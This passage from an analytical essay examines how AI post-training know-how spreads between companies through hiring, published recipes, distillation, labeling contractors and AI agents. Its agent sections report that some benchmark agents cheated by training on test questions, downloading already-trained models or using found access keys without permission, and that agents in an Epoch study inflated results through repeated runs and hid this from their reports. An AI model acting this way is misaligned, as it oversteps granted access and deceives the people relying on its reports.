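To enforce a noncompete, the old employer does not have to prove that anyone used a secret. English courts will enforce one if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid noncompetes in Britain, lasting six months for some people who worked on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers.

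A one-year noncompete would have kept the four OpenAI researchers who signed with Meta in June 2025 from working on the Muse Spark project at all, and a six-month one would have left them only about three months to contribute. Within a year, some of their knowledge of particular models and settings would have gone out of date. Their general judgment would have lasted longer, but it would not have improved while they were away from large training runs.

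Noncompetes also delay people who have taken nothing, and they stop a new employer from using skills that the old one has no right to own. California law gives more weight to the employee's freedom to work. An AI company there can restrict access to its code, check its download logs and ask a court to make a former engineer return copied files. It cannot recover the engineer's sense of when to distrust a reward model in these ways, so it has to persuade the engineer to stay or have colleagues learn the same skill.

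## How companies have learned post-training without hiring from rivals

Companies can also learn post-training without hiring people who have done it for a competitor. They can follow published work, train on a stronger model's answers, buy labeled data from contractors who also serve their rivals, or give the job to AI agents. If outsiders reach the same results this way, recruitment is only one of several ways the knowledge spreads. Confirmed examples are scarce, though, because few teams publish all their members' previous employers.

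### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarization models

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tested how much an outsider can reproduce from published material by rebuilding the training behind OpenAI's 2020 summarization models from scratch. They worked at Hugging Face, the Mila institute in Montreal and a laboratory of the Chinese games company NetEase, and none of them had co-written OpenAI's paper on those models.

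They had more than the paper to go on, because OpenAI had also released its comparisons, code and a finished model with 1.3 billion parameters. They chose summaries over the broader tasks of InstructGPT because a summary is short, a bad one is easy to recognize, and training runs finish sooner. Even so, they listed 25 details that someone repeating the work should know. These are some of them:

| Detail | How they settled it | Why it matters |
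|---|---|---|
| Mark the end of a summary with a different token from the one that fills empty space | They rejected a common practice | If the two are the same, training ignores both, and the model often never learns to stop |
| How to set the reward model's last layer before training | They followed OpenAI's code, because the paper had a typo | For a model 2,048 numbers wide, the printed formula could give starting values about 45 times too small |
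| What to do when the prompts run out | An "educated guess" that OpenAI shuffled and reused them | OpenAI trained on a million attempts, but the released set had only 116,722 prompts |
| How to score a summary that never ends | They inferred a fixed score of −1 from OpenAI's finished model and an earlier project | The reward model learned to score only complete summaries, so its score for any other is meaningless |
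| Switch off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training | They followed earlier work | With it on, the same text gets a different probability each time, which makes the KL penalty unreliable |

The end-of-summary token was an easily missed detail, like the height of the capacitor in Collins's laser, but anyone could copy it once Huang and colleagues had written it down.

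The reproduction worked. Reward models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters matched 63%, 67% and 69%, respectively, of the human choices in a set they had not trained on. The AI judge, GPT-3.5, chose summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model over human ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat OpenAI's released model, though this is less impressive because both were at least twice as big.

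Two runs with the smallest model had higher total reward than the others, so a team choosing by reward alone would have picked one of them. But their summaries were rated better than human ones less than 20% of the time when GPT-3.5 was the judge. The model had started running whole sentences together without spaces, and its KL divergence from the starting model had reached about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. With a penalty strength of 0.05, a divergence of 85 reduced the reward by 4.25 points, so the reward model must have overrated the garbled text by enough to make up for it.

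Published material therefore provided the algorithm, the settings and, after some investigation, most of the details. Huang and colleagues did not learn from it how to collect preferences, because they used comparisons OpenAI had already paid for. Some batches of those comparisons were odd. Their smallest reward model was right 77% of the time on one batch and 51% on another, which is no better than chance. OpenAI had documented the batches too thinly for them to find out why, but someone who had supervised the labelers might have remembered.

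The reproduction appeared three and a half years after OpenAI's paper, but this is weak evidence of difficulty because there is no sign that the group worked on it for most of that time. The group's use of OpenAI's code matters more, because a company normally keeps its code when an engineer leaves. Outsiders who have the code may therefore be better placed in some respects than a former employee who does not.

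### Open recipes up to 2026

By 2024, leading companies were training models to do much more than summarize Reddit posts. Other developers have since published recipes for much more capable assistants, and Lambert and Timbers compared the main recipes in Interconnects.

| Recipe | Main steps | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute, November 2024) | Instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | How to build the raw model, which came from Meta, and how to manage repeated rounds of human comparisons |
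| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Reinforcement learning on a raw model to produce examples of reasoning; instruction tuning on selected examples; more reinforcement learning; tuning on the best answers; a final round of reinforcement learning | The training data and the original training code |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute, November 2025) | The three steps of Tülu 3, adapted to a reasoning model | How to create the example answers, most of which came from the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek |

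DeepSeek's reinforcement learning uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages it, is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and is right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

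Anyone can copy the formula, but it works only with problems of suitable difficulty. Timbers noted that the report on the Chinese model GLM-5 describes filtering problems by difficulty and ordering them, and that these choices had produced strong gains. Recent reports by Nvidia and Microsoft hardly discuss filtering or ordering.

The Allen Institute's recipes are easier to follow than DeepSeek's because the institute releases its data and code, but they are also simpler than those leading companies use. Lambert said the team built Tülu 3 to beat the results of Meta's much more complicated Llama 3 process. For Olmo 3, the team later added reasoning to its existing recipe instead of rebuilding R1's. He thought this was easier but left less room for improvement.

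Olmo 3 also shows that a company learning post-training may need different methods from the leading companies. Its developers made preference data without a judge by having a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, then counting the larger model's answer as the better one. They trained on these pairs with DPO, which most leading recipes had dropped by then. Lambert argues that a model picks up flaws when it imitates another company's outputs, and that DPO helps to reduce them. A company that generates its own examples has less need for DPO, so a newcomer who copied only the latest recipes might leave out a helpful step.

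#### How a published method spread in 2026

In January 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published a way to merge several specialist models into one, which it called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. DeepSeek used it for its V4 model in April, and Nvidia for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June. Each had more than ten specialists. The method works roughly like this:

1. Developers train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and web search.
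2. A general model answers a prompt in its own words.
3. The specialist in that field reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. Training moves the general model's probabilities toward the specialist's.

For each token, the general model pays a cost of

log(general model's probability / specialist's probability)

If the general model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the specialist would have given it 0.2, the penalty is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the token less likely. If the specialist would have given it 0.9, the penalty is −0.41 and training makes the token more likely. The general model gets feedback on every token, whereas an automatic check of the final answer would give it only one score.

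The idea spread from one company to another, and from China to the United States, within five months, probably in large part because it was published. Timbers said that a team with working reinforcement-learning software needs only modest changes to add the method. But Xiaomi is not a clear example of learning without hiring, because Luo Fuli, who leads its model team, had worked at DeepSeek. According to Timbers, an update to DeepSeek's V3 paper had already suggested training specialists and combining them.

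Nvidia's report shows how incomplete even a long and generous account can be. It includes a table of how much of each specialist's skill the general model recovered, which Lambert and Timbers took to mean

share recovered = (final score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score)

A model that starts at 50, learns from a specialist that scores 70 and finishes at 65 has recovered 75% of the 20-point gap. Lambert, who has written a textbook on the subject, could not tell from the report which version of the model the process had started from. Timbers offered a plausible reading. This part of the report does not count as codified knowledge, because competent outsiders had to interpret it.

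#### How close the open recipes are

Olmo 3 came in sizes of up to about 30 billion parameters and was never meant to match the largest commercial models. The best downloadable models come much closer, trailing the best closed ones by some months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had "very good" benchmark results in October 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi. But Moonshot and DeepSeek publish finished models and partial descriptions, not all the data and code, so outsiders can use or adapt their models but not build one themselves.

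Lambert and Timbers also noted that Nvidia has not released its specialist models or the intermediate versions of its general model, which researchers would need to study why some model mergers fail. They added that companies reveal very little about how they divide computing power between pretraining and post-training. Lambert used to ask companies about this and found it the hardest decision to get them to discuss, because it shows where they expect progress or feel weak. He also thought a team could improve a working recipe piece by piece fairly safely, but would find it hard to rebuild one from scratch.

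Microsoft was cautious in training MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026. It trained three broad specialists where others had trained ten or more, merged them by instruction tuning on their answers, and finished with a longer round of reinforcement learning. Timbers admired this restraint because he had seen several recipes fail when a team changed too much at once. A new team may not be able to learn from a published recipe, even a complete one, which steps to leave out in its first year.

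Experienced hires may have played a part in some of these cases. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, co-founded DeepMind. Timbers worked at DeepMind before he joined the Allen Institute, though partly on game-playing algorithms, and he arrived only after Tülu 3. DeepSeek is known for hiring young graduates of Chinese universities, so R1 is the strongest example of learning post-training without hiring from rivals, though DeepSeek may have had another kind of help.

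### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can skip much of the work of post-training by learning from a model that someone else has trained, which researchers call distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Schulman said in 2024 that smaller companies distilled other developers' models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists three things one model can learn from another: its answers, its reasoning, and its judgments about which answers are better and why.

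The simplest form of distillation resembles instruction tuning. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce them. The stronger model can also replace human labelers in judging answers, and a reward model trained on its choices then reproduces many of its preferences.

Both forms transfer results without the reasons behind them. Suppose a company spends six months discovering that one reward makes its assistant flatter people and another does not. A competitor that copies the finished assistant gets the honest answers but never learns about the failed reward, so it could make the same mistake when it starts its own reinforcement learning. It also inherits any biases the first company missed.

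#### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, and in 2026 both accused Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reported larger figures that Anthropic published in September. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives the figures for OpenAI.

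| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | More than 151 million between May and July 2026 |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | More than 12 million in 14 days in July |
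| OpenAI, November | A group with a core that OpenAI linked to Moonshot | Up to 16,000 requests over two days in July, from more than 4,000 users |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 are far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million, but close to the roughly 162,000 comparisons Anthropic used to train its first RLHF assistant. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, DeepSeek used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would make Claude a substitute for a reward model. If so, this is the most direct allegation that one company acquired another's reward-modeling results without hiring anyone.

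The accusers have an interest in making copying look important, and they cannot see how the answers were used. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not measure them precisely. The three companies accused in February had not replied to Fox News when it published. American security agencies similarly accused six Chinese companies in September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of these disclosures shows how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

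Business Today raised the possibility that Moonshot had used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3, which came out on July 16. The activity that OpenAI described began on July 1 and reached the scale in the table on July 24 and 25. Most of it therefore came too late for the first release of K3, although it could have helped with a later version.

OpenAI has also tested how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher model's full reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from users. It trained two copies of the same student on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the answers, summaries and actions that a user would see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead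 only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and it fell behind with less. This suggests that visible outputs provide much of the benefit, and that a company's own later training can make up for some of the missing reasoning.

A company that copies a rival's model outputs also has to keep copying as the rival's models improve. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's claim that MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A company that understood how Anthropic had achieved the improvement would have had less need to collect new outputs.

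A better test of the value of copying may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. If the accused companies depended heavily on Claude, their next models should fall further behind. Keeping pace would mean that they had either learned to do the work themselves or found another model to copy.

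A model trained on another model's answers can pick up what that model learned from a third. Lambert and Timbers suspect that Chinese developers train on both their own specialists and the leading closed models. The training data for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling included answers from Moonshot's Kimi. If Anthropic's allegation against Moonshot is right, some of what Anthropic's staff taught Claude could have reached Inkling through those answers, though nobody has shown that it did.

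None of the allegations shows that the accused companies managed without experienced recruits. Distillation still requires someone to choose the questions, discard bad answers and run the training, and a company could have hired a rival's engineer to do that. Distillation reduces the skill a team needs, but it also makes any one person's contribution harder to identify.

### What labeling contractors see

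Know-how can also pass between rivals through data contractors, because one contractor often works for several of them. Scale AI and Surge AI recruit and manage people who write examples and compare answers. Mercor is best known for finding specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, who can write difficult questions and the rubrics for grading the answers.

A contractor has to see the client's instructions to do this work. These may explain which of two good answers to prefer, when a refusal is too cautious, and how to balance accuracy against tone. Labelers often see answers from unreleased models as well. The choice of tasks can reveal what a client finds difficult, and when a client rejects a batch, the contractor also learns which instructions people misunderstood.

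Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale had kept thousands of pages of such material in online documents that anyone with the link could open. They included manuals that Google had marked confidential, which described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard and how workers could help fix them. The documents also covered projects for Meta and xAI. Such a manual would give a competitor a written record of judgments that researchers usually make in conversation.

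Contractors do not normally learn how the client mixed their data with other data, how strong a KL penalty it used, or which batches improved the final model. They can therefore teach a new client how to get consistent labels, but not how to train a model on them.

Clients evidently thought this knowledge was worth protecting. When Meta agreed to buy nearly half of Scale in June 2025, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. Scale's customers worried that Meta might learn their research priorities. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but it had begun to reduce the work before the deal, so its decision is weaker evidence of the same worry. Scale said it would protect customers' data, and the clients' reactions do not show that Meta received any information.

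At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack through LiteLLM, a free software package that connects programs to AI models. A group of extortionists said it had taken Mercor's data, but Mercor did not say at the time whether the attackers had obtained any client's material. WIRED reported days later that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. The extortionists' claims are not good evidence that instructions or rubrics reached a competitor.

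This route is also hard to separate from hiring. Contractors' project managers gain experience across many clients and can move to an AI company, as Scale's chief executive did when he joined Meta. A developer that buys data from an experienced contractor is paying for the time of people its rivals helped to train, even if it has hired no one from them.

### AI agents as post-trainers

If AI agents could do post-training well, a company might need neither a rival's staff nor a rival's outputs. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well agents can do it. Each agent gets a small model that has not been post-trained, one test to improve its score on, and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The agent must find data, choose a method, write the code and run the training on its own. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1%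 for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained.

Agents had improved a good deal by November. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for the raw version of Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with four billion parameters. These are some of them, with scores in percent:

| Test | Raw model | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 0.0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
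| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 6.1 | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 0.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of seven tests | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

On the weighted average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the raw model and the developer's version. The comparison favors the agents, because they could train a separate model for each test, while the developer's version had to handle all of them. The comparison also covers only one small model, so the result is not directly comparable with the one from March.

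The differences between tests matter more for reward modeling. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at using tools, where a program can check the result. It did worst on open-ended requests, where an AI judge decides which answer is better, and recovered only about a quarter of the gap. Developers invented reward models for this kind of task. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on open-ended requests, and both agents came close to or passed the developer's version in health conversations, so agents can do well on some judged tasks.

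Some agents in the original benchmark cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a version of the model that someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A company that relied on agents would need people who could recognize such tricks, which takes much the same skill as noticing that a model has exploited its reward.

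Other researchers have raised the scores by organizing the agents' work for them, largely by building the routine of a good research team into software. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several such systems. AutoTrainess divides the job into planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. DataMaster tries different ways of preparing data and saves what it learns for later attempts. RSI-Dojo generates a large number of post-training exercises that developers can use to train the skill into the agent.

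#### Finding a new method

PostTrainBench mostly tests whether agents can apply published methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI set a harder task. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each to invent a better one, with 3,000 hours of chip time per agent and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method.

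GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after equal time, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous reading, but that doesn't account for how considerably its method slowed training. Sol's improvement seems to have come from existing techniques it had already learned.

Both agents inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score, and their private reasoning showed they knew this was misleading. Sol's report did not mention the repeats. Someone with experience of noisy training runs would know to check for this, but a company that used agents because it lacked such people might have believed the report.

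Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but they did not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by copying part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. The researchers then gave Fable 5 the paper itself, and it fell short too. Like the British laboratories that tried to build a laser from the literature, the agents could not turn a written account into an equally good result. However, the test covered one method and a few attempts, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

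Agents may be more useful inside a company that already has good data and tests. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague request. Sol could presumably use software and tests that OpenAI's staff had built over several years, which an outsider renting the same agent would not get.

In one respect, agents are the clearest case of learning without hiring, because nobody helps them during PostTrainBench's ten hours, but their skill comes from papers and code that specialists wrote and from post-training by companies such as OpenAI. A newcomer that rents an agent is therefore buying some of the know-how of the developer's staff, on terms the developer can change.

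## What statistics on staff moves show

Comparing many staff moves can average out some of the coincidences that make a single departure hard to interpret, such as a new data center opening in the same month. Investors and data companies have counted moves between AI companies, and economists have tested whether companies benefit from hiring AI staff. Older studies of engineers, financial analysts and scientists looked more closely at what people take with them when they leave.

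### Flows between AI companies

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which reported in May 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

SignalFire invests in young AI companies and promotes its database of careers as an advantage over other investors, so it had a reason to publish striking numbers. It did not say how many people either ratio was based on. If eight engineers had moved one way and one the other, one more move in the second direction would have cut the ratio from 8 to 1 to 4 to 1.

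A difference in company size can also produce a lopsided ratio. Suppose company A has 3,000 engineers and company B has 500, and 2% of each company's engineers leave for the other in a year. Sixty people go from A to B and ten go from B to A, a ratio of 6 to 1, although engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. Dividing by headcount would correct this, but SignalFire does not say whether it did so.

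Differences in hiring distort the ratio of moves between two companies, even after dividing by headcount. Suppose companies A and B each have 1,000 engineers, and during the year A hires 200 and B hires 1,000. If each finds 4% of its recruits at the other company, 40 people go from A to B and 8 go from B to A. The ratio is 5 to 1 because B had five times as many jobs to fill. SignalFire acknowledged part of the problem, noting that Anthropic was a fashionable startup and that DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff who were ready to move.

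The ratios are therefore reasonable evidence that more engineers moved to Anthropic than from it, but weaker evidence of which company engineers preferred. SignalFire (2026) did not update the ratios in its next annual report.

Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These figures leave out moves from those companies to DeepMind, so they can't replace the 11 to 1 ratio.

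Zeki also calculated how many people each company hired for every one who left. SignalFire had published its own version in 2025, which OODA Loop reported, and the results were very different. Growth has a large effect on this measure too. If a company's staff grows by a share g in a year and a share q of them leave, then

hires per departure = 1 + g / q

The figure is 2 at a company that grows by 10% and loses 10% of its staff in a year, and 16 at one that grows by 150% with the same losses. The last column below shows what the figure would be if every company lost 10% of its staff a year.

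| Company | SignalFire, engineers | Zeki, research and advanced engineering | Average yearly growth in that staff (Zeki) | Expected figure if 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 | 152% | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 | 97% | 10.7 |
| Meta | 2.07 | 3 | Not given | – |
| Google | 1.17 | About 2 (DeepMind only) | 27% | 3.7 |

Growth alone would put the three companies in the order that Zeki found. Anthropic still does better than its growth predicts and OpenAI does worse, which suggests a real difference in how readily people leave. The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, while Zeki's ratios cover shorter periods. But SignalFire also found better retention at Anthropic, where 80% of recruits were still there after two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. Those figures are equivalent to losing about 11% and 18% a year.

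The gap between 2.68 and 22 for Anthropic is probably largely due to differences in which staff are counted. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) includes software, infrastructure and data engineers as well as machine-learning specialists. Zeki covers a narrower group and leaves out managers and executives. When Max Schwarzer, a vice president at OpenAI, became an ordinary member of Anthropic's technical staff, Zeki's rules could have counted him as an arrival at Anthropic but not as a departure from OpenAI.

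Zeki's breakdown by specialty comes closer to measuring moves in post-training. Among people who left DeepMind, 19.2% specialized in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan describes this as a net loss in the field, but the percentages alone don't show one. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 leavers. Their number would then have risen, though their share of the staff may have fallen.

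Large flows of staff can also have little to do with reward modeling. Axios reported that more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI by the summer of 2026. On a chart of staff moves, that flow would look far larger than the loss of OpenAI's four post-training leaders, but Apple's lawsuit over the moves concerns hardware.

### Whether hiring AI staff pays

Economists have looked for the effects of such moves in company accounts. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They identified about 1.2 million people by searching job titles and descriptions for AI keywords, then followed them from employer to employer. Their main results cover 3,502 listed companies, of which 2,189 had hired AI staff, from 15,964 employers.

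For each company, they calculated an "AI pool", which measures how much AI work its recruits' former employers did:

AI pool = sum over former employers of (share of recruits from that employer × AI staff as a share of its workforce)

For example, a company hires ten AI specialists, eight from an employer where 5% of the staff work on AI and two from one where 1% do. The hiring company's AI pool is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1%, or 4.2%. The researchers then predicted each company's sales from its materials, capital and labor, and checked whether companies with a larger pool sold more than predicted.

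A larger pool of AI staff went with slightly higher sales. The estimated effect of about 0.005 means that doubling the pool went with roughly 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies had found an effect four to six times as large for information-technology staff in general, but there are about ten times as many of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that, relative to the number of people involved, the gain from AI staff is two to three times as large as the gain from information-technology staff in general. This conclusion depends heavily on their estimate that AI staff are 0.2% of the workforce. If the keywords used to identify AI staff missed half of them, the advantage over other technology staff would largely disappear.

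The gains from hiring came mainly from recruits whose former employers had flat hierarchies or regularly ran rapid experiments, such as testing two versions of a product on users. Once the researchers accounted for those two qualities, the AI pool by itself no longer had a clear effect. People from such companies had more varied jobs and received larger raises when they moved, which supports the idea that they had learned skills a new employer could use.

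The measure of flatness is questionable, though. It divides an employer's staff by its number of management levels, so a company with 100,000 people and ten levels scores 10,000, while one with 100 people and three levels scores 33. Some of the apparent benefit of hiring from "flat" companies may come from their size.

Successful companies may also find it easier to recruit from the best employers, so their recruits may be a result of success instead of its cause. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce noncompetes, which affect who can move but should not otherwise affect the hiring company's sales. The effect was still positive, but it became so much larger that they drew conclusions only from its direction.

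If the result applies to post-training, a recruit from a small team that designed, ran and judged its own experiments should be worth more than one who handled a single step in a large organization. The people who built InstructGPT would be closer to the first kind of recruit than most of their successors.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied how staff moved among 23,596 listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They ranked the companies with PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages. A company scores highly if it hires from other high-scoring companies, so ten recruits from Microsoft may raise its position more than ten from a little-known supplier.

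AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022, as the share of AI recruits going to the tenth of companies that hired the most rose from 56% to 73%. But leading companies often lost their places. In the United States, about 73% of the companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90% for other kinds of staff. Meta's effort to regain a leading position in 2025 by spending on recruitment would not have been unusual in this market.

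A company's position was also associated with its enterprise value, which Li and colleagues use to mean the cost of buying the whole business, including its debt. When a company's PageRank score rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the next year. This held after they accounted for the size of its workforce and its assets. A larger AI staff, however, was no longer associated with a higher value after these adjustments.

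Li and colleagues also followed companies that suddenly rose in the ranking, matching each with a similar company that did not. The risers were worth about 10% more afterwards than their matches, and their revenue increased, but their earnings did not clearly rise. Recruits may have brought valuable knowledge, or investors and job seekers may have noticed the same promising company at the same time. The researchers accept that their data cannot separate these explanations.

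Neither study contains much information about the companies in this history. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout both study periods, so they are absent from the 2026 network and can appear in the 2025 study only as former employers. Both studies also define AI work broadly. Li and colleagues searched for 213 terms, including "RLHF" but also "semiconductor" and "virtual reality", and their main results do not distinguish between matching jobs.

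### Patents as a trace of knowledge

Sales and share prices show only whether a company did better after hiring. Patents can show whether it used something from a recruit's old employer, because a patent has to cite the earlier inventions it builds on. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) compared the locations of patents that cited important semiconductor patents with the locations of similar patents that did not.

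In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, patents were unusually likely to come from near the patents they cited. Almeida and Kogut traced the careers of important patent holders and found that moves between local companies helped to explain this pattern, because engineers took knowledge from one employer to the next and so kept it in the region.

This predicts that new post-training methods will reach other companies in the San Francisco area sooner than companies elsewhere. But publication can overcome the distance. Xiaomi's method for merging specialist models reached Nvidia in California within five months of being published.

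Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) asked when hiring brings in new knowledge, in *Learning-by-Hiring*. They studied engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones, and used patent citations to see whether the new employer drew on the old one's work. It was more likely to do so under three conditions:

- The company did not rely heavily on its own earlier inventions.
- The recruit's expertise was far from what the company already knew.
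- The recruit worked outside the company's core technology.

Meta's hiring in 2025 met the second condition, since the new staff had built reasoning models and Meta had none. An established laboratory that hires one more expert in ordinary reward models should learn less. The third condition is less encouraging for AI companies because post-training is central to all of them. Recruits will usually join a group that already has its own way of working and may not want to change it.

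### What happens to leavers and their colleagues

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tested whether people work as well after changing employers, as they should if skill belongs entirely to individuals. It followed 1,052 top-ranked stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts' performance is unusually visible because professional investors rank them by name every year. Of those who changed employers, 46% did poorly in the following year. Average performance among those who moved fell by about 20% and had not recovered five years later.

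The decline depended on where analysts went and with whom. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that it was worst for those who moved alone or to a weaker bank. Analysts who moved between equally strong banks did worse for two years, while those who brought teammates or joined a stronger bank showed no significant drop. An analyst seems to depend on research assistants, data systems and a sales force that knows how to use the reports, and much of this stays behind when the analyst leaves.

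By the same reasoning, groups such as the four OpenAI researchers who signed with Meta on one day should do better than someone who joins a competitor alone. Experts who move from a large company to a startup should struggle. Thinking Machines Lab is a partial test, because its founders moved as a group but to a company with far fewer resources. Inkling was respectable but did not lead the field, which loosely fits the prediction.

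However, an analyst's ranking measures personal performance better than anything available for post-training. Analysts write reports under their own names, and their bank's wealth has little effect on whether their stock forecasts come true. A post-trainer shares credit with dozens of people, and the result also depends on the raw model and the number of chips. Someone who moves to a company with a tenth of the computing power may therefore make better decisions than before and still produce a weaker model.

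The loss to the old employer is even harder to measure, because people often resign when a project is already going badly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) avoided this problem in *Superstar Extinction* by studying deaths. They compared the later work of coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly with that of similar scientists whose collaborators had lived. The coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The decline depended more on shared research subjects than on physical distance.

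In a post-training group of 50 people, a loss of that size for everyone would be like losing about three more people besides the one who left. That would matter to the company, but an outsider could hardly detect it in the next model. A resignation could have a smaller effect than a death, because a former colleague may have written things down before leaving and can still discuss published work. It could also have a larger effect if the person joins a competitor and persuades others to follow.

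### Why none of these data identify reward-modeling skill

The older studies depended on public records that post-training mostly lacks. A patent requires the inventor to publish the method, so a company that wants to keep a training recipe secret has good reason not to apply. Papers are the nearest substitute, but they have become less complete. Nolan cites a 2025 report that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that DeepMind's hiring advantage declined as the publication rules tightened. If the rules drove people away, secrecy was both reducing the written record and increasing staff moves, and a simple count would not show whether the knowledge spread through publications or through staff moves.

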